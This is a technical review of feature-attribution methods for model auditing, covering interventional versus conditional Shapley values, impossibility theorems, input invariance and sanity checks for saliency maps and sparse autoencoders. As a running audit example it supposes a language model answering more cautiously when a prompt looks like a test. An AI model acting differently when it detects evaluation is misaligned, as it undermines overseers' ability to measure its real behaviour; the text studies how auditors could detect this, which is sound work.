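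In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the opposing camp's axiom, that two models which behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. This is stronger than implementation invariance, which requires equal credits only if the models agree on every possible input. Suppose the correlation rises to 1, so that x₁ = x₂ throughout the data. The models x₁ and x₂ then give the same output on all the data. Conditional credits are ½ and ½ for both models, but interventional credits are (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other, which the axiom rules out.

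No attribution method can be true to both the model and the data here. Completeness and dummy together force the credits (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, so any method that satisfies both properties must treat the two models differently, even though they agree on real data. At a correlation of 0.8 the contradiction disappears, because the models then disagree on real data.

A smaller dispute concerns symmetry. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each equals 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. At (2, 2), both rules give x₁ a credit of 0.1 and x₂ a credit of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi counted this kind of result as a violation of symmetry, since the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because x₂ is further from its mean and so does more to explain why the output is above average.

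### Why intervene?

Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument that separates a person's real features from the numbers entered into a program. Real age and real experience depend on each other, but anyone can enter an age of 20 and 35 years of experience, and the program will return an output. The entries cause the output, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. The expected output after fixing the entries in S is therefore exactly v_int(S), which can be computed without knowing what causes what in the outside world.

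Janzing and colleagues were responding to SHAP, the popular software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its documentation gave the conditional value as the theoretical target, but the program approximated that value by treating the features as independent, which amounts to computing the interventional value. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional value was the correct target, and they warned others against "improving" the approximation.

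One of the improvements they had in mind came from *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The paper proposes that v(S) be the best guess at the model's output from the features in S alone, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. It applies this method to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under this method lowered it most under SHAP's.

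Nobody knows the correct credits for that customer, so both camps also ran simulations. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the true credit as each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the interventional credit by definition. Aas and colleagues defined the true credits as the Shapley values computed from the real conditional distributions. In a test with ten skewed features, SHAP's original method had an average error of 1.182, and their best method had 0.199. The simulations don't settle much, because in both papers the method that did best was the one that estimated the quantity defined as the truth.

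### Why stay near real data?

Frye and colleagues object that intervention evaluates a model on inputs unlike any it has learned from. They call these inputs "off-manifold", the data manifold being the region of input space that real examples occupy. With x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, consider the model

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

On real inputs the bracket is zero, so h equals x₁. At (1, 1) its interventional credits are 6 and −5. These describe how h responds when the two features differ, which never happens in the data. Any other number in place of 5 would fit the training data equally well, so the credits are largely an accident.

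Their best experiment tests both definitions against a correct answer that doesn't depend on either. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy copy of the same hidden bit, except that in 1% of points the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified all the points correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to those five features. Interventional credits failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional credits failed far less often. The interventional rule combines features from different points, and the combinations are often outliers themselves.

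The answer key here concerns why a point is unusual in the data. The experiment doesn't establish what the forest computes, though a perfectly accurate detector could reasonably be expected to respond to the same thing. Frye and colleagues also prove that if a model outputs the true probability of an outcome, then v_cond(S) is the probability of that outcome given the features in S, which doesn't depend on the model. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 forests, one for each subset of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional credits of one fixed forest. These credits may be what a scientist wants, but an auditor would get the same credits for any equally good model.

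### Defects of both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, regard the choice as a catch-22. The interventional value depends on how a model extrapolates. If a data set contains x₁, x₂ and their product as a third feature, almost every intervention produces an input whose third feature is not the product of the first two, and the model has learned little about such inputs.

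The conditional value has a different problem: it depends on which features somebody chose to list. Add to the central example a third feature, x₃, that is an exact copy of x₂. The model still reads only x₁. With three features, x₁ arrives first in a third of the orders and contributes 1, and in the rest it arrives after x₂ or x₃ and contributes 0.2. Its credit is

φ₁ = ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · 0.2 ≈ 0.47

and the two unread features get about 0.27 each. Adding a column that changes no output has moved the majority of the credit to features the model ignores. With nine copies of x₂ in total, x₁ keeps only 0.28. The interventional credits stay at 1 for x₁ and 0 for everything else. As Kumar and colleagues point out, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers because one listed a stand-in for the sensitive feature and the other did not.

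The conditional value is also hard to estimate, because every subset of features needs its own conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues train an additional network to supply these, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on tables. Both approaches require the auditor to trust another model besides the one being audited.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. They argue largely that people want things from an explanation, such as advice on how to change a decision, that neither kind of Shapley value directly provides.

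### Does the purpose decide?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include SHAP's two creators, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each value suits a different job. Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to know how to get a better decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

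That result was inevitable. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so a feature's interventional credit equals the change from setting that feature to its average. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) makes the same observation about its own house-price example. The case still illustrates the difference well, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use cannot help the applicant.

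In the second case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Conditional credits recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional credits did, because they also went to genes the lasso had dropped. But interventional credits did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional credits took six hours. So even when the aim is to learn about the world, choosing a better model can make conditional credits unnecessary.

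Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, likewise holds that each distribution correctly answers a different question, and adds a third that tracks the effects of changing a feature in the world. For example, someone who loses weight may also lower their heart rate. Neither v_int nor v_cond represents this properly, because v_int holds the heart rate's distribution fixed and v_cond does not distinguish causes from mere correlates.

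An attribution meant to be true to the data still requires further choices, such as which scale to average on. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that conditional credits match the statistical evidence each characteristic carries if the model gives the true probabilities and the method averages probabilities rather than log odds. Suppose that, given the known features, the log odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log odds gives 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, and converting the result back to log odds gives about 1.05.

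### Splitting the credit

Michiels and colleagues try to avoid the choice by reporting both effects. When feature i joins the features in S, they split its conditional contribution into two parts:

direct part = E[ f(x on S and i, X elsewhere) | x on S ] − E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) | x on S ]

dependent part = E[ f(x on S and i, X elsewhere) | x on S and i ] − E[ f(x on S and i, X elsewhere) | x on S ]

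The direct part is the effect of fixing feature i while the remaining features keep their old distribution. The dependent part is the effect of then updating that distribution given feature i. In the central example, x₁ has a direct part of 0.6 and no dependent part, while x₂ has no direct part and a dependent part of 0.4. An auditor can see that the credit for x₂ comes entirely from its correlation with x₁. The direct parts satisfy dummy but not completeness, since they add up to 0.6 and the output is 1 above average.

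In their motivating example, a risk model reads one feature and ignores another that is correlated with it. In a court, the model reads criminal record and ignores race. In a hospital, it reads high heart rate and ignores obesity. They want race to get no attribution because the model doesn't use it, but they want obesity to get some because losing weight could lower the heart rate. The argument about obesity relies on a causal claim that the correlation alone doesn't support.

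If the causal order is known, the attribution can use it. In 2019, Christopher Frye and two colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up symmetry. In the central example, if x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets a credit of 0.8 and x₁ gets 0.2. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. It also means two auditors with different views about the world would report different credits for the same model.

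### Which value suits an audit?

Most influence claims in a safety audit are about what the audited model uses, which favours interventional attribution. Suppose that test prompts usually combine a multiple-choice layout with the word "evaluation", and that the layout makes a language model more cautious but the word has no effect. Conditional attribution would assign some of the credit to the word, because the word predicts the layout. An auditor who deleted the word to see the model's ordinary behaviour would find the model just as cautious as before.

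But intervention tests the model on inputs that never occur, where it can behave differently, so the resulting attribution can mislead. Replacements that fit the rest of the input reduce this problem. The swap of "vodka" for "champagne" was such a replacement, since it left a message that somebody might plausibly send.

Proxy discrimination, by contrast, is a reason to use conditional attribution. A lender can remove sex from a model's inputs and still disadvantage women if the model relies on features that stand in for sex. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A second version agreed with the first on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but hardly responded when only the recorded sex was changed. Over the whole data set, the interventional credit for sex in the second version was zero, while the conditional credits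 for the two versions were similar. An auditor who relied on the interventional credit would have cleared the second version, even though it treats people almost exactly as the first does.

Conditional credit is a weak test for proxies because it cannot separate a proxy from a legitimate criterion that happens to differ between groups. If x₂ in the central example is a sensitive feature, it gets a conditional credit of 0.4 whether x₁ is a relevant qualification or a pretext. Chen and colleagues found that conditional credits flagged body mass index in a mortality model that didn't use it, and they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

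*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a different use of Shapley values, in which a classifier is trained to guess each person's group from the credits that the model's features receive. If the classifier does better than chance, that counts as evidence of unequal treatment. This method can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the outcomes balance. But if a model uses only x₁, the classifier will succeed whenever x₁ differs between the groups, whether or not that difference is legitimate. Ferrara's separate test for rankings checks whether group membership still matters among people with the same task-relevant features. Somebody must first decide which features are task-relevant, and no value function can determine that.

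Realistic replacements may also make an explanation more persuasive without making it more useful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of analysts using Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, found that the conditional version significantly raised the analysts' confidence but did not improve their accuracy.

An auditor can't tell from the label "Shapley value" which rule produced a number. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional value as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey want studies to state the value function they used. For conditional credits, the list of features and the method of estimating their correlations belong in the audit report too, since either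 can change the result without any change to the model.

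## Can attributions that satisfy the axioms answer an auditor's questions?

If an audit report names the method, baseline and value function behind every credit, readers can check how the auditor got the numbers. But most readers want to know what the model would do if the input changed a little, such as whether it would answer more cautiously if the prompt looked more like a test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that credits satisfying completeness and linearity can be no better than random guessing for answering such questions.

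### The question as a hypothesis test

Let z measure how much a prompt looks like a test. It is 0 for ordinary conversation, 1 for the prompt under investigation, and higher for prompts that look even more like tests. Let f(z) be the probability that the model answers cautiously. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: raising z slightly above 1 does not raise f

H₁: raising z slightly above 1 raises f

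The auditor applies some rule h to the credits, where h(credits) is the probability of declaring H₁. The rule can be as clever as anyone likes, but it has no other information about f. Two numbers measure how good it is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(credits) among models for which H₀ is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(credits) among models for which H₁ is true

Sensitivity here means the detection rate, not the axiom. Both numbers are worst cases over a whole class of models. An auditor who ignores the credits and declares H₁ 70% of the time has a detection rate of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that every rule obeys

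specificity ≤ 1 − detection rate

so no rule based on the credits can guarantee more than this auditor gets by guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the auditor asks about inputs close to the actual one, while the baseline used to assign credits, or a fair share of the baseline distribution, lies further away. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are sufficient, and neural networks can easily compute those.

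### Why the credits can't decide

Three models show how the proof works. Each has one feature, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1.

| Model | f(z) for z up to 0.5 | f(z) for z above 0.5 | f(1) − f(0) | Raising z slightly above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5z | 0.5z | 0.5 | raises f |
| B | z | 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves f alone |
| C | 1.5z | 1 − 0.5z | 0.5 | lowers f |

Completeness assigns the whole difference to the only feature, so z gets a credit of 0.5 in all three models. The auditor's rule receives the same number each time, so it must declare H₁ with the same probability, p. Because H₁ is true of model A, the detection rate is at most p. Because H₀ is true of model B, the specificity is at most 1 − p. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which proves the theorem.

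A rich enough class of models contains one with any given combination of credits and local effects, even when the models have many features or the attribution method averages over many baselines. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness, dummy and linearity fix each feature's credit separately, so one can change the function for one feature without changing the credits of the others. With many baselines, the credit for z is f(1) minus the average output over the baselines, and one can reshape f far from the input until that average takes any desired value.

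The theorem shows that satisfying both completeness and linearity does not make a method's credits informative about local behaviour. The same argument applies to using credits to find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature (one that merely happens to go with the right answer in the training data), or what a person should change to get a different decision. People sometimes misreport the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity are incompatible, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

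### Two tempting inferences

A positive credit does not imply a positive effect. Model C is more cautious at z = 1 than at the baseline, so z gets a positive credit, but making the prompt look even more like a test makes the model less cautious.

A feature can also have zero credit and still affect the output. Suppose f rises from 0.2 at z = 0 to 0.7 at z = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.2 at z = 1. The credit is zero because f is the same at z = 0 and z = 1, yet halving z from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of a cautious answer by 0.5. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the model's answer doesn't depend on whether the input looks like a test would miss a large effect of the feature they suspected.

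Even in a simple model, the credit and the slope can have opposite signs. For f(z) = az + bz², with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, the credit for z is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. If a = −0.6 and b = 0.4, the credit is −0.2 and the slope is +0.2. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the credit and the slope have opposite signs with probability 1/8.

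The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which violates completeness. Wherever the gradient is non-zero, it gives the correct direction for a small enough change, but it does not show how small the change has to be.

### Running the model instead

An auditor who can state a question precisely enough to test it can answer it more simply by changing the input and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that doing this repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods.

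Ordinary sampling theory shows how many runs this takes. Suppose the auditor wants the average effect of raising each of d features, over random inputs near the actual one. For each feature, draw n nearby inputs, run the model on each with the feature as it is and with the feature raised, and average the differences. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that all d estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − η when

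n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2d/η)

For ten features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, n is about 1,200. With two runs per draw, the ten features need about 24,000 runs in total. The bound does not depend on how complicated the model is, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it.

The number of runs is manageable for ten features but not for every word in a long prompt. The same calculation gives about 4.2 million runs for 1,000 features, so the auditor has to choose a few candidates first. The auditor also has to define "nearby", which for text means writing down a set of edits, such as replacing one drink with another. A different set may give a different answer. Since the method estimates an average, it can easily miss an effect that appears on one edit in a million.

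### Total contribution or local slope

Completeness also conflicts with weak dependence on the input, a property that looks just as reasonable. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) define it in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* for piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and compute a single linear function in each. The credits within a region must depend only on the weights and bias that apply there, so they are constant across the region. The argument is that if the model computes the same function throughout a region, its features should have the same importance throughout.

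Their example involves integrated gradients, and a continuous version of it is

f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂)

where g has slope 1 up to x₁ = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, h has slope 3 up to x₂ = 1 and slope 1 beyond it, and both start at zero. Whenever both features exceed 1, f is simply 3x₁ + x₂.

| Input | Output | Credits from baseline (0, 0) | Slopes at the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 1 |
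| (2, 2) | 8 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10, 6 | 3, 1 |

Feature x₂ looks more important at the first input, the features tie at the second, and x₁ looks more important at the third, even though the model treats all three inputs identically. The credits differ because they include contributions from between the baseline and the region's edge, where x₂ had the steeper slope. The Shapley value gives the same credits here.

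The general proof uses a looser notion of completeness, which requires only that the output, or its difference from the baseline output, be recoverable from the credits and the inputs. A linear function of D features has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, but an attribution has only D. Under weak dependence, two different functions must therefore share the same credits, and no one can recover both functions' outputs from them. This step requires the credits to vary continuously with the weights and bias, which the proof does not state. Without this condition, one could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits.

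The conflict does not arise for networks without biases, for models that are linear everywhere, or when the input and the baseline lie in the same region. In the last case, the total contribution is the slope times the distance, so the two notions of importance coincide.

Srinivas and Fleuret escape the conflict by giving credit to the biases as well as the inputs. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ (slope with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ + Σ (slope with respect to bias bₖ) · bₖ

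In the example, two ReLU units produce the changes of slope, and their biases contribute −2 and +2 at all three inputs. The slopes stay at 3 and 1, and all the contributions add up to the output. This explanation satisfies both properties, but it includes a number for every bias in the network. It also loses implementation invariance, because adding a unit that always outputs 1 and then subtracting 1 at the end changes the list of bias contributions but not the function. The original conflict returns when Srinivas and Fleuret compress the whole list into a single image.

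### Advice that has to jump

Someone affected by a decision has recourse if they can change the decision by changing the input. Similarly, an auditor may want to know which small edit would make a model refuse a dangerous request. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points toward a change that would achieve the goal whenever such a change is within reach. They call it robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that people with nearly the same features get nearly the same advice.

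Suppose a model computes f(x) = x², and a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 but can move x by at most 2. If x is above 0.75, the user has to move right, because moving left by 2 would not raise the output enough. By symmetry, the user has to move left if x is below −0.75. Between these points either direction works. An attribution whose sign tells the user which way to move must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though the user could succeed by moving either way.

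They prove that for any δ > 0 and any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Here δ is the furthest the user can move. The goal must be achievable for some pair of outputs but not already achieved if the user doesn't move, and the user must have room to move along a line longer than δ. The theorem does not assume completeness or linearity. The theorem does not establish that every model has this problem, but even a quadratic can have it, so most realistic models probably have it somewhere.

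Fokkema and colleagues tested several attribution methods on a program that rejects profile pictures when the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is too small. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value. LIME, which fits a simple model to the program's outputs for altered versions of the picture, gave either zero everywhere or the same large positive value everywhere, depending on how the researchers divided the picture into parts. Darkening the background would have helped, but using any of these attributions as advice would not have, because brightening or darkening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast.

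If an attribution can't provide both recourse and continuity, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse. Continuity is also less important to an auditor who just wants one edit that works. An attribution can have both properties if the inputs with acceptable outputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The attribution can then point to the nearest acceptable input. A linear classifier has such a region, but a complicated network generally won't. Another option is to report all directions that work. Near x = 0 in the example, the explanation would be "left or right", which doesn't need to change abruptly as x crosses 0.

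### A different winner for each neighbourhood

The methods also disagree because they approximate the model over different sets of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the original model. They differ in the neighbourhood they use for the fit and in how they measure the error. The plain gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood around the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses the line from zero to the input, and KernelSHAP uses versions of the input with some features switched off.

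For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient gives a slope of 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives an average slope of 1. Which is better depends on whether the auditor is asking about a small change near x = 1 or the change from 0 to 1.

| Change to the input | Real change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise x by 0.1 | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
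| Set x to 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let f be the model being explained, G the class of simple models available as explanations, and d(f, G) the smallest worst-case error that any member of G achieves over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). For example, if f(x) = x² on inputs from 0 to 2, the explanations are straight lines, and error is measured as absolute error, then d(f, G) is 0.5, which the line 2x − 0.5 achieves. The tangent at x = 1 has almost no error near that point but an error of 1 at x = 0 and x = 2.

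The theorem needs few assumptions, but its conclusion is weak. A straight line can be expected to miss a curve somewhere, and the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may contain nothing that interests an auditor. If f itself belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem no longer implies that the explanation fails anywhere. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that exactly recover the original model when it is simple enough to be recovered. This is a sensible sanity check, but passing it guarantees nothing about models that are not simple.

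### Are the worst cases relevant?

An auditor examines one trained model, so they may not need a method that works on every function in the huge class these theorems cover. Training may also favour smoother functions than the ones in the proofs, but the auditor would still need evidence that the audited model is one of the smoother ones.

A limit on how fast slopes can change shows how such evidence would help. Suppose a model has one feature and its slope changes by at most β per unit of input. If z has credit c and the baseline is a distance L below the input, then

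slope at the input ≥ c/L − βL/2

so the credit establishes that the slope is positive if c is greater than βL²/2. With β = 4 and a baseline at distance 1, the credit would have to exceed 2, which is impossible when the output is a probability. With a baseline at distance 0.1, any credit above 0.02 is enough. An auditor with a local question should therefore use a nearby baseline, even though most advice on baselines favours a neutral and often distant one. Nobody has a useful value of β for a large language model, and a word cannot change by 0.1.

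Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what background knowledge makes an explanation useful. They start from the class of all functions that the model might be. The recipient first learns the model's output at one input and discards every function that gives a different output there. The recipient then learns the explanation and discards every function that would have received a different one. The explanation counts as informative if this second step lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining class, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. Discarding a few unusual functions isn't enough, because the rest may still be able to fit almost any labels.

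By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if both the slopes and the rate at which they change are bounded. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative about trees whose depth has a known limit. The result for deep trees is more surprising, since SHAP averages over large parts of the input space. It holds because the credits at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can fit random labels on all the other points without changing those quantities.

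Interventional credits depend on unrealistic inputs, as Frye and colleagues objected, and this can also make them uninformative. In an example from Günther and colleagues, x₁ = x₂ throughout the data and the model is a step function with an average output of zero. Interventional SHAP is then uninformative, by their definition, about the model's behaviour on real data.

A gradient can be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' standard and still give the exact slope at the input, which is all that some questions require. Yet the standard counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, and they have no measure yet of how much reduction an auditor would need.

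They suggest that developers supply extra information with the explanation. For example, a developer could certify that the gradient changes by no more than a stated rate within a stated distance of the input. For models with bounded slopes, that certificate makes the gradient informative. Without such information, they find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions are appropriate for auditing or for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns explanations of individual decisions. But an outside auditor who distrusts the developer would also have to verify the certificate, which may be harder than answering the original question by direct testing.

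Developers could instead deploy a simpler model whose class is known, but replacing a tree model with a linear one of equal accuracy may change which features appear as the reasons for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models trained on the same split of the data and found that attributions agreed perfectly within a class but often differed between classes, even when the predictions matched. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that rankings of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once.

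### What an auditor can still claim

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. But the report, including the checklist, would be the same for models A, B and C, so the reader still couldn't tell what effect a more test-like prompt would have.

An influence claim is safest when it describes a comparison that someone has run, such as "Changing 'vodka' to 'champagne' left the reply in Russian." That claim does not depend on any axiom. "The word 'vodka' had little influence" is a broader claim, and a low attribution score is weak support for it.

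Credits can still help an auditor decide which of several thousand words to test first. But an auditor who tests only high-credit words will miss features like the one that raised the output and then lowered it again. Testing a random sample of low-credit words as well takes little extra work and lets the auditor estimate how often low-credit words affect the output.

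## Which changes should leave an explanation unchanged?

An auditor who repeats an analysis after something has changed, such as the input encoding or the training seed, needs to know whether the explanation should stay the same. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the data or model that don't affect its output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose rejecting a method when one of its invariances conflicts with the task. For example, a method with implementation invariance gives the same explanation for any two models that compute the same function, so it can't support claims about mechanism, which may differ between those models.

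### Moving the origin or changing the units

Take the model f(x) = 2x at the input x = 1, where the output is 2. Now suppose somebody stores the same quantity with 3 added, as u = x + 3. The model still works if its weight stays at 2 and its bias falls by 6:

g(u) = 2u − 6

The input is now u = 4 and the output is still 2. The two models give the same output in every case, so it would be odd to say the feature matters more in the second. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposes an axiom called input invariance, which requires an attribution to ignore changes to the input that make no difference to the model.

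The table gives the credits for this shift and for a change of units to u = 10x, with the model's weight divided by 10 to compensate.

| Method | Original | Shifted, u = x + 3 | Rescaled, u = 10x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline stays at 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline converted along with the input | 2 | 2 | 2 |

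The gradient passes the shift test but depends on the units, while gradient times input is independent of the units but fails the shift test. Integrated gradients passes both tests if the baseline is converted in the same way as the input. If someone forgets to convert the baseline and leaves it at 0 after the shift, the credit rises to 8. The method still satisfies completeness, since g(4) − g(0) = 2 − (−6) = 8. But u = 0 stands for x = −3, so the credit correctly describes a comparison with x = −3 instead of x = 0.

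Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using two networks with identical weights. One took pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other took pixels coded from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different explanations for the two networks. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same explanation for both, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which changes with the encoding. But this method also gave different explanations when they added a different amount to each pixel. They even designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation for a digit without changing the network's prediction.

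Auditors should want input invariance, because otherwise a developer could change an attribution by changing how the model's inputs are encoded. A person looking at the digit would notice the cat, but Kindermans and colleagues don't see how anyone would notice the equivalent in a language model. One precaution is to specify the baseline as a real input instead of a list of numbers. If the baseline for "vodka" is the word "water", its embedding shifts along with the other words' embeddings, whereas the zero vector stays fixed.

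### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so randomising a trained network's weights should change its explanation. Adebayo and colleagues checked this for saliency maps, which display attributions as images. In one test, they randomised an image classifier layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

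The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the pixels' credit. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute credit was still similar to the original. With the signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

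Many people used these results to choose methods, but later work has weakened them considerably. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit is the only object in its picture. A correct map for a trained network therefore highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may well highlight it too, in which case the maps are similar because of the task. They built tasks in which the correct map for the trained network was known and should differ from the random network's. In one, they pasted an espresso next to a baboon and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the sanity check.

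*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems with the test. The first is that random noise scores well. The test gives a method a higher score the less its maps from before and after randomisation resemble each other. Two maps of independent random numbers hardly resemble each other, so a method that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an excellent score.

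The second problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the model is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones, and φ ignores a pixel, then the model ignores that pixel for every possible g, including a random one. A method that satisfies the dummy axiom must give the pixel zero credit both before and after randomisation, and this agreement lowers the method's score on the test. Binder and colleagues also compared the maps with the effects of blurring parts of the image. Guided backpropagation predicted those effects better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, despite its poor score on randomisation.

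So the test is useful for rejecting methods but not for ranking them. If a method gives the trained and random networks the same explanation on a task where their explanations should differ, an auditor can't use that method to support claims about the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that principle, but think the condition may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

### Random networks with readable features

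More recently, sparse autoencoders have done poorly on the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. They had another language model describe each feature and use the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

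Random networks probably score well because they still give the same word the same starting activation each time. Many of their features responded to only one word or a few, which made those features easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random embedding, the scores fell to near chance. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the standard scores don't measure this. An auditor who finds a readable "deception" feature may therefore have found a detector for the word "lie".

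Other scores are better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that most measures based on labelled data favoured the trained network, especially those that test how well a few features predict a known concept. Part of the gap comes from the networks themselves, since an ordinary classifier applied directly to their activations scored 94% on the trained network and 84% on the random one. One of the benchmark's measures favoured the random network.

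Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explanation instead of the model. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest as usual. These versions scored 0.87 for readability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. In the version that kept directions close to random ones, the directions could still move substantially. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Even so, the gaps in scores are small enough that a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

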